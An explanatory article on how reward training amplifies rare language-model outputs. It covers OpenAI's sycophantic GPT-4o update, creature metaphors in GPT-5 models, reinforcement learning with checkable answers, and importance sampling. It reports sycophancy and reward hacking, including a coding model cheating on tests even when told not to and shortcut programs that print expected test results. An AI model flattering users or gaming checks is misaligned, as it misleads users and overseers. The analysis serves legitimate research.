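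OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

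This account fits the covariance formula. The covariance of a behavior with a sum of rewards is the sum of the separate covariances, so one reward can offset another that favors agreement, until their relative contributions change. Suppose the primary reward contributes −0.25 to the mean reward gap and each of three changes adds 0.1. Any two changes leave the gap negative, but all three make it positive. That would explain how changes that "looked beneficial individually" could together cause sycophancy, as OpenAI suspected.

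OpenAI's review also relied partly on user feedback, the signal that had caused concern. The company tested the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, among other measures. If users rate agreement highly, such a test will favor a sycophantic model for the same reason training does. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

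Still, the incident is only moderate evidence for the mechanism. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no reward gaps, KL divergences or results from training without the new reward. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the change came from tilting, or whether the new answers had been rare before.

Memory is a partly different explanation for sycophancy, because it changes the prompt instead of the reward. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that adding a matching description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models, without further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

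OpenAI's later remedy resembles the correction that Shapira and colleagues derive. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These results suggest that a penalty can work in a widely used product, but they don't isolate its effect, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

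## Goblin metaphors in OpenAI's GPT-5 models

A year after withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to a reward. Its models had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contains more figures than the company published about sycophancy. It also reports that the habit spread to prompts where the reward never applied, which the formula for the ideal tilt doesn't predict.

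### How OpenAI traced the habit

OpenAI first saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

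Creature words became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found many of them in answers to users who had selected "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. Its system prompt specified a playful, nerdy mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The company applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. The supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the example answers that the model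 learned to imitate, also contained many creature words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against such words to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other animals unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

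### Reading the figures as a tilt

A 175% rise is a factor of 2.75. For a rare word, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so the log odds rose by about $\ln 2.75 \approx 1.01$. If every response with a goblin had the same reward advantage Δ over every response without one, an exact tilt with βΔ = 1.01 would produce this rise. At β = 20, an advantage of 0.05 would be enough. The same calculation for "gremlin" gives βΔ = 0.42.

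Such a change barely shows up in the usual measurements. Suppose the word appeared in one of 10,000 responses. Raising this to 2.75 in 10,000 takes a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats and changes the average reward by less than 0.0002 times Δ. This fits OpenAI's remark that no failing evaluation or spiking training metric pointed to the problem.

The figures for the Nerdy personality imply a much larger difference. Its mention rate was 26.7 times the average (66.7/2.5), while the rate in all other responses was 0.34 times (33.3/97.5). Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy, a difference of 4.4 in log odds.

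The reward probably explains only part of this factor, because a prompt that asks for playful language probably makes goblins more likely even in a model that has never received the reward. OpenAI's training measurements suggest that the prompt, or some earlier training, explains most of the difference. If mentions rose by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt, the ratio between the two rates stayed constant during that training, so it must already have been large at the start.

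The 175% rise is also poor evidence that the habit spread beyond Nerdy users, because they could account for the whole increase. The Nerdy shares come from the later investigation, but if they were the same just after the launch of GPT-5.1, the other 97.5% of responses contained $2.75\times0.333=0.92$ times as many goblins as all responses had before the launch. The training measurements without the Nerdy prompt and the continued rise in GPT-5.5 are better evidence of the spread.

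The 76.2% figure measures the direction of the reward's preference in each dataset but not its size. It also doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in general. By the covariance formula, the word would become more common in either case, but penalizing only "goblin" would leave any general preference for whimsical creatures in place.

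OpenAI published neither the base rates nor the tilt strength, so goblins could, for example, have gone from appearing in one in 10,000 responses to one in 3,600, or from one in 100 to one in 37. It is also unclear how much of the change between models came from this reward, since GPT-5.1 differed from its predecessor in other ways.

### The spread to other prompts

The ideal tilt acts on each prompt separately. If every output for a prompt gets zero reward, the model's answers to that prompt don't change. Under the ideal tilt, the Nerdy reward would therefore have left every other personality unchanged.

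A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts. As a simplification, suppose the log odds of mentioning a goblin are $a_x+b$, where $a_x$ depends on the prompt and $b$ is common to all prompts. An exact tilt would raise $a_x$ for the Nerdy prompt only. If training raises $b$ by 1.01 instead, the odds grow by a factor of 2.75 for every prompt. A rate of 2% under Nerdy would become 5.3%, and a rate of 0.026% elsewhere would become 0.07%. OpenAI observed nearly equal relative increases, which a change in a shared parameter would produce.

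The most detailed outside experiment only partly supports this explanation. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, and varied the system prompt during training. They then measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts, including ones that gave the model the persona of a noir detective or a merchant and one that prohibited creature words.

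| Training of Qwen3-4B | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| The same, with a KL penalty on answers without a system prompt | 61.0% | 4.5% |

The habit spread widely when trained under the generic prompt. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, it mostly stayed there, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others. They attribute the difference to how closely a training prompt resembles the model's default character. In Qwen3-4B, behaviors tended to stay more narrowly confined when the training prompt moved the model's internal activations further from where they were with no system prompt (a correlation of 0.72).

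How far the habit spread also depended on earlier training. Averaged over three training prompts, goblin training led the model to mention goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere. When the model had first learned the habit without a system prompt, the same training produced rates of 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had produced a rate of 46.4% elsewhere, so the second stage spread the habit further even though it used only specialized prompts.

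These results raise doubts about whether Nerdy training alone would have been enough. OpenAI's models may already have tended to mention goblins under ordinary prompts, or the reused outputs may have spread the word to those prompts. The comparison is imperfect because the goblin experiments taught the word through direct imitation, while OpenAI used a reward. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model under a programmer prompt on a coding test that it could cheat. The model cheated on 49.8% of problems under that prompt and on 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat.

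The penalty in the table suggests a remedy, which is to measure KL divergence on prompts where the behavior should not change. This might work less well against a slight increase in the use of a rare word. A rise from near zero to 39.4% adds a lot of KL divergence, but a rise from 0.026% to 0.07% adds only about 0.0003 nats, so the penalty would do little to prevent it.

### Reusing a model's outputs as training data

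OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. A reward for playful style makes creature words more common in the model's outputs, some of these outputs become fine-tuning data, and a model trained on them uses the words even more often.

Such a loop can compound in the same way as training that keeps resetting the reference point of its KL penalty. If each round tilts the previous round's model by the same reward with strength β, the model after $k$ rounds is

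$$\pi_k(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\beta r(y)}}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_k}$$

where $Z_1,\dots,Z_k$ are the rescaling constants of the rounds. So **k rounds of tilting with strength β equal one tilt with strength kβ**.

Suppose a word appears in one of 10,000 responses and each round multiplies its odds by 2.75.

| Rounds | Responses with the word | KL divergence from the previous round (nats) |
|---|---|---|
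| 0 | 0.01% | – |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.006 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 71% | 0.12 |

Each round moves the model at most about 0.12 nats from its predecessor, and the ten divergences add up to only 0.38 nats, but the final model is 6.0 nats from the original. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one could miss most of the change.

Training a new model on an earlier model's outputs can carry over the effect of an earlier reward. The new model would otherwise start again from a low base rate. A later reward then adds to the effect. Reuse alone adds no tilt, because a model that learns to reproduce another model's outputs exactly uses "goblin" as often as that model did. Reuse can also move a habit between prompts. If a developer used answers written under the Nerdy prompt as examples of ordinary answers, the ordinary mention rate could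 jump toward the Nerdy one. OpenAI did not say whether its data included such examples.

Choosing which outputs to reuse for training also tilts the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) analyzes a loop in which people see K outputs and choose one with probability proportional to $e^r$, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. This is soft best-of-n with β = 1, so for large K, $t$ rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF with a KL coefficient of $1/t$. Each round can multiply a rare output's probability by at most K, and this limit compounds. With the four candidates that some image generators offer, ten rounds could make an output up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely.

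Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the loop uses only selected outputs, the model eventually produces only the highest-reward outputs. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows individual preferences to differ, and reaches the same limit when the differences disappear. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *SIFR* that image models also collapse in practice when developers repeatedly retrain them on their own outputs, weighted by reward.

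Fresh data weakens the loop. Let a share $s$ of each round's data come from the tilted model and the rest from the original distribution. If a round of tilting multiplies a rare word's frequency by $g$, the frequency after the next round is approximately

$$p_{t+1}=(1-s)\,p_0+s\,g\,p_t$$

When $sg<1$, the word's frequency settles at $p_0(1-s)/(1-sg)$. With $g = 2.75$ and 20% reused data ($s = 0.2$), the word becomes 1.8 times as common as it was at first. For the same $g$, $sg$ exceeds 1 when more than 36% of the data is reused, and the word spreads until it is no longer rare. At 50%, it would eventually appear in about 21% of responses, even if it started in one in 10,000.

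Ferbach and colleagues prove that adding original data in every round keeps the KL divergence bounded, but this example shows that a rare word can become common despite the bound. With 50% original data, every output keeps at least half of its original probability, so the KL divergence of the original model from the retrained one never exceeds 0.69 nats. The other half of the total probability can still go to outputs that mention goblins.

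How much this loop contributed to GPT-5.5's creature metaphors is unknown. OpenAI found creature words in the fine-tuning data but did not report what share of the data contained them or compare models trained with and without those examples. Because GPT-5.5 started training before the company identified the reward, the reward may also have contributed directly.

### Disagreement about the origin

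Before OpenAI explained the habit, outsiders had suggested several causes, including enthusiastic human raters and training on code. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested the GPT-5 models with a few short prompts, ten times each. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two mentions of goblins in 100 answers. The author took the results as evidence against human feedback as the cause, then conceded the point when OpenAI published its account. Ten samples were too few to settle the matter, because a model that mentions goblins in 1% of its answers will produce none in ten answers about 90% of the time.

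OpenAI's account doesn't fully confirm the theory about raters either, because it does not say whether people or another model provided the Nerdy reward.

Another objection is that the words appeared well before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the first "gremlin" in the blogger's own chats to November 2024, with GPT-4o, and the first "goblin" to March 2025. Ace Linguist suspects that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where users jokingly call themselves goblins and gremlins, and that a casual tone brings them out. One person's chats can't establish a trend, and the blogger calls the link to training data a guess. But the two explanations are compatible, because a tilt can only amplify an output that the base model already produces, and the original probability may have come from social media. OpenAI also acknowledged that the habit may have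 started before GPT-5.1.

*the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts OpenAI's explanation and argues that similar leaks between training conditions are probably much more common than the known cases. In its view, people noticed this one only because the habit involved a single, searchable noun. A shift in how a model frames ambiguous questions, for instance, would be far harder to spot. The argument about detection is convincing, but the essay has no data on how common such leaks are.

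Counting how often a word appears doesn't show how often it is misused, even when the word is easy to search for. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone has to judge whether each mention fits its context. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend measuring how often an expression occurs separately from how often it is inappropriate. They reviewed releases up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. They also note that user reports can't isolate the training mechanism behind these habits.

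## Rare correct solutions in reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often want to make a rare output common. A model may solve a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and developers train it to succeed every time. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or run code against tests, and give a reward of 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. This approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a standard way to train reasoning models.

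### The tilted success rate

Let $p$ be the base model's probability of solving a problem. Tilting gives every correct output a weight of $e^{\beta}$ and every wrong one a weight of 1, so the odds of success grow by a factor of $e^\beta$, and the new success rate is

$$q=\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

At β = 5 the factor is 148, and a success rate of 0.1% becomes 12.9%. At β = 10 it becomes 96%.

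Tilting multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the base model finds an algebraic solution ten times as often as a geometric one, so does the tilted model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with a method in which a copy of the model is given one correct solution and then guides the model's other attempts. That method favors solutions that resemble the example over others that are equally correct.

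As β grows without limit, the tilted model approaches the base model restricted to its correct outputs. Sampling from the base model until an answer passes the check gives the same distribution. If the base model's success rate is $p$, the KL divergence of this limit from the base model is $\ln(1/p)$, which is 6.9 nats when $p$ is 0.1%.

### Base models ahead at large k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems. For a single problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. A success rate of 0.1% gives a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. To estimate it, researchers draw $n\ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers that include a correct one:

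$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test whether RLVR extends what a model can solve. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared RLVR-trained models with their base models, which were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They made similar comparisons on programming and visual problems. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 given many attempts. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base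 model also solved.

They also followed one Qwen2.5-7B model through training on 2,000 competition problems.

| Updates | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

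Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Only the first effect is consistent with an exact tilt. With a correct checker, an exact tilt raises the success rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it raises pass@k for every k. The decline in pass@k on the training problems therefore means that training departed from the exact tilt and made some problems harder for the model.

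Large gains on some problems can hide losses on others when k = 1. Suppose a base model solves every problem 10% of the time, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 60%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the base models' lead. Code rarely passes a full set of tests by chance, and when the researchers read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. The evidence that the trained model's solutions already existed in the base model is weaker. It includes a measurement of the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, but for only two problems.

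### Whether training adds new solutions

A language model gives practically every text some probability, so strictly speaking, training can only reweight texts the model could already produce. It is more useful to ask whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities, because the success rates of individual steps multiply. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 56 million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the rate per step to 95%, the model completes it 7.7% of the time. In practice the model has gained a new ability, although its success rate on each step rose only by a factor of about 1.4.

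Advocates of longer training also dispute the limit. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe their earlier method, ProRL, as showing that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. Yet their 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 samples per prompt. When they raised this to 512 samples, its average mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0, while further training with 16 samples ended at 62.0. This is good evidence that too few samples can cause a plateau. But the scores measure single attempts, so they can't show whether the model learned to solve problems that its base model never solves.

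In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested that more directly for 20 released models, including ProRL v2. Yang counted a problem as newly solvable only if the starting model completed all eight of its attempts and got them all wrong, and Yang subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from answering correctly more consistently.

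Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and found that only five were new physics solutions. Yang gave the starting model 56 more attempts at 121 of the 144, and it solved 87, so eight attempts are far too few to establish that a model can't solve a problem. The result also depends on how "unsolved" is defined. ProRL v2's net gain rises to 6.7 points if the definition includes problems on which the starting model sometimes ran out of tokens. All 20 trained models started from models that already produced long chains of reasoning, which may have left less for RLVR to add.

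In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on 976 others, with 256 attempts at each. The trained model solved 38 of the 265 problems that the base model had never solved, but no longer solved 152 of the 711 that the base model had.

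The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 152 losses against 38 gains. But it could explain many of the gains, since 21 of the 38 rest on a single correct answer. Only three rest on five or more, while the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times.

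A second experiment gives better support for real gains. Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight training samples had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. They reason that one success in eight already implies a pass@256 of nearly 100%, so further training on such a problem can't make more problems solvable but can still narrow the model's outputs. In a single training run, their full method, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems.

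Research on the models' internals is divided too. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but had one by the end. These features could be part of a new skill or could make existing solutions more frequent.

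Overall, the evidence favors Yue and colleagues' account of typical training runs, at least for open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't support the claim that RLVR can never extend a model's range.

### An output must appear in a sample first

The formula for the ideal tilt applies to every output, including those that have never been sampled, but a training algorithm learns from samples. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples for a prompt is correct is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a success rate of 0.1% and eight samples, this is 0.8%, so about 124 of every 125 groups of eight contain no correct solution.

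| Base success rate | After an exact tilt at β = 5 | Chance of a success in 8 samples | Chance of a success in 160 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 7.7% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 0.08% | 1.6% |

The last column corresponds to 20 epochs with eight samples each, the schedule that Chen and colleagues used. If the success rate stayed at 0.1%, the model would have an 85% chance of never solving the problem during the run.

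GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each sample in a group by subtracting the group's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all the rewards are zero, so are all the scores, and the problem has no effect on that update. If one of eight samples is correct, it receives a score of 2.6 and each of the others −0.4, so the algorithm strongly reinforces a rare success when one appears.

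Some algorithms also learn from groups of failures. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without normalizing it away, so the model became less likely to repeat them. This frees probability for solutions that have not appeared yet, but only slowly. Removing wrong outputs that make up half of the probability, and scaling up the rest by the same factor, would raise a 0.1% success rate to only 0.2%.

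Drawing more samples per prompt helps find rare correct solutions, within limits. With 512 samples per prompt, a solution with a 0.1% chance per sample appears in 40% of groups. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the share of samples from groups with both right and wrong answers rose from 41% to 62%, but some benchmarks still didn't improve. A model can also become more likely to produce a solution it has never sampled by learning the steps from other problems.

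Cai and colleagues instead supplied the missing solutions. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on 20 worked solutions to problems near or beyond the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The result supports the sampling explanation, but the new solutions came from a teacher, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning would have found them alone.

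### Shortcuts that pass the tests

The same barrier delays the amplification of rare bad outputs. A program that detects the tests and prints the expected results also earns a reward of 1, but training can't reinforce this trick directly until the model samples such a program.

The delay is likely to be much shorter for a general trick than for the solution to one problem. Suppose each has a probability of one in 100,000 per sample, and training covers 7,500 problems with eight samples each for 20 epochs. The solution has only 160 chances to appear, so the probability that the model finds it is about 0.16%. If the trick works on every problem, it has 1.2 million chances and will appear about 12 times on average. Each appearance can make the trick more likely on every problem, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

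Hard problems are the most vulnerable to cheating. The ideal tilt preserves the relative probabilities of all passing outputs, honest or not. If the base model solves a problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and cheats once in 1,000, then ten of every eleven passing answers are cheats, both before and after tilting. At β = 10, the tilted model would cheat on about 87% of its attempts.

Two experiments from earlier cases fit this account, though neither tests it fully. Zhao and colleagues' coding model learned to cheat, but we can't tell from its final rate of cheating how rare cheating was at the start or how long it took to spread. In the clinical experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, invented vital signs spread only after a delay, but the training notes were fixed in advance, so new samples could not have caused the jump. A low rate early in training therefore doesn't guarantee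 a low rate later, but it is still unclear how much of the delay comes from sampling.

A milder effect is common in mathematics. Chen and colleagues note that a checker that tests for an answer in a particular format rewards the format as well as the reasoning, and they attribute part of the early gains from RLVR to better formatting.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent training recipes drop the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues did so because earlier work found it can hurt when the reward is exact, and Yue and colleagues omitted it from most of their controlled experiments. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the objective then does not refer to the base model. A model that always gives the same correct answer therefore scores as well as one that gives a hundred different correct answers.

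Even without a KL penalty, the trained model can be a tilted version of the base model, because training starts from the base model. *RL's Razor* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, this is the base model restricted to its correct outputs, which is also the tilt's limit as β grows.

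However, real algorithms may not preserve the ratios between correct outputs. For example, a model might give a wrong answer 89.9% of the time, a common correct solution 10% of the time and a rare correct solution 0.1% of the time. If it has a separate parameter for each output and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the common solution's probability grows faster because it is already higher, as in the REINFORCE example of Huang and colleagues.

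| | Before training | Exact tilt to 90% success | Gradient training to 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct solution | 10% | 89% | 90% |
| Rare correct solution | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Ratio | 100 | 100 | about 890 |

Both methods reach the same success rate, but gradient training leaves the rare solution at its original probability. If another problem requires the rare approach, a model that has learned to prefer the common one may fail on it. This is one plausible reason for the decline in pass@k at large k. For the same reason, a shortcut more common than the honest solution could displace it more than the ideal tilt predicts.

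Restoring a small KL penalty may not help. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 fell considerably. That coefficient corresponds to β = 1,000, at which the ideal tilt would solve almost every problem the base model can solve. The penalty therefore hardly constrains the target, and its effect on pass@128 must come from the training process. A stronger penalty does constrain the target. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated GRPO updates with a KL penalty settle at a success rate above the reference model's, which depends on the reference model's success rate and the penalty's strength.

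Other parts of the training process can keep the model close to its starting point. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that developers rarely train until convergence. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in limit on each update made the model diverge much more slowly from its initial version, even without an explicit penalty. But this limit is relative only to a recent version of the model, so small steps can add up to a large tilt, as with repeated rounds of goblin training.

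Dropping this kind of limit can also make training fail. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO got worse over time on sparse rewards when it had no penalty for moving away from the model that generated the samples. The penalty stabilized the updates, but it didn't preserve a base model, because the models were trained from scratch.

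## Estimating rare outputs before and after tilting

Training can't directly reinforce an output that never appears in a sample. Developers face a similar limit when predicting which outputs training will amplify. A few thousand samples show what a model usually does, but almost nothing about an output it produces once in a million attempts. To measure how often it occurs, researchers need either far more samples or a way to make the output common while they study it.

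### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the event common by drawing outputs from a different distribution, the proposal, and then correcting for the change. Let π be the target distribution, μ the proposal and A the rare event. From n outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$ drawn from μ, the estimate of the event's probability under π is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\mu(y_i)}\,\mathbf 1[y_i\in A]$$

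The indicator equals 1 if $y_i$ belongs to A and 0 otherwise. If the proposal μ produces an output 100 times as often as π does, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average as long as μ gives some probability to every output in A that π can produce.

The ideal proposal would be π restricted to A, but computing its weights requires the probability we are trying to estimate. Exponential tilting is the classical substitute. Suppose A consists of all outputs with a reward of at least t. If the proposal is π tilted at strength β, each output has weight $Z e^{-\beta r(y)}$, which is at most $Z e^{-\beta t}$ inside A. The tilt makes the event common, and the bound on the weights prevents any single output in A from dominating the estimate. In large-deviations theory, the natural choice of β makes the average reward under the proposal equal to t.

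For example, a fair coin gives at least 90 heads in 100 flips with probability $1.5\times10^{-17}$. Tilting by the number of heads at β = ln 9 turns it into a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 58% of its 100-flip sequences contain at least 90 heads. With 1,000 sequences from the tilted coin, the estimate of the original probability has a standard error of about 7% of the true value, while direct sampling would take about $7\times10^{16}$ sequences to see the event once. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) discusses the same example, but its sample sizes ($10^{45}$ for direct sampling and $10^{28}$ with the tilt) don't agree with the binomial formula.

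### How many samples are enough

The main theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis is that importance sampling needs about $e^{L}$ samples, where $L=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$ is the KL divergence of the target from the proposal. When $L$ is 10 nats, this is about 22,000 samples. Typical outputs of the target are about $e^L$ times rarer under the proposal.

The theorem has a condition: the logarithm of the density ratio must usually be close to its average, L, for outputs Y drawn from the target. With $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, the average error in estimating a quantity whose mean square under the target is at most 1 is no more than

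$$e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi(Y)}{\mu(Y)}>L+\frac t2\right)}$$

With $e^{L-t}$ samples, the average weight will probably be much less than its expected value of 1. The upper bound is loose. Making its first term 0.1 would take $10{,}000\,e^L$ samples. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives a similar lower limit of about $e^L$ samples that applies even if the weights have infinite variance.

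If the event is also rare under the target, even an estimate of zero has a small absolute error, so a useful estimate needs a small relative error. L then becomes the KL divergence of the target, conditioned on the event, from the proposal. With direct sampling from the target, this divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ for an event of probability p, so the theorem requires about 1/p samples.

The condition on the density ratio fails in the case that matters most here, when tilting makes a rare behavior common. Suppose tilting raises a behavior's probability from one in a million to one half, and the reward depends only on whether an output has the behavior. The KL divergence is 6.2 nats, and $e^{6.2}$ is about 500, but 500 samples from the base model will almost certainly not include the behavior. Half of the tilted model's outputs have a density ratio of 500,000 and the other half have a ratio of 0.5,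 so the average log ratio is far from the value for either group.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give a condition that also covers this case. Along a sequence of problems, the estimate becomes accurate in the limit if and only if the number of samples grows much faster than the density ratio for nearly all of the target's outputs in the event. In the example, this requires many more than 500,000 samples.

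### Predicting a tilted model from base-model samples

Before any training, a developer can use importance sampling to predict how often a behavior would occur under a planned tilt. The developer samples outputs from the base model, which is the proposal, and gives each one the weight $e^{\beta r(y)}$. The predicted frequency is the behavior's share of the total weight, so the developer doesn't need to know Z and can reuse the same samples for every β.

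This works well for moderate tilts of well-behaved rewards. If the base model's rewards are standard normal, the log density ratio has a standard deviation of β under the tilted model. The last column shows the density ratio when its log is one standard deviation above average, a more cautious guide to the sample size.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ | $e^{\mathrm{KL}+\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
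| 2 | 2 | 7 | 55 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 90 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 160,000 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 270,000 | 40 million |

For a rare behavior, the same calculation can fail completely. Ninety percent of samples of 100,000 outputs contain no example of a one-in-a-million behavior, and for those samples the calculation predicts a frequency of zero at every β. At β = 13.8, with a reward advantage of 1, the true frequency is 50%. If the sample contains one example, the prediction jumps to 91%. The average prediction over many such samples is about 9%. This average equals the behavior's frequency under soft best-of-n with n = 100,000, which weights its draws in the same way.

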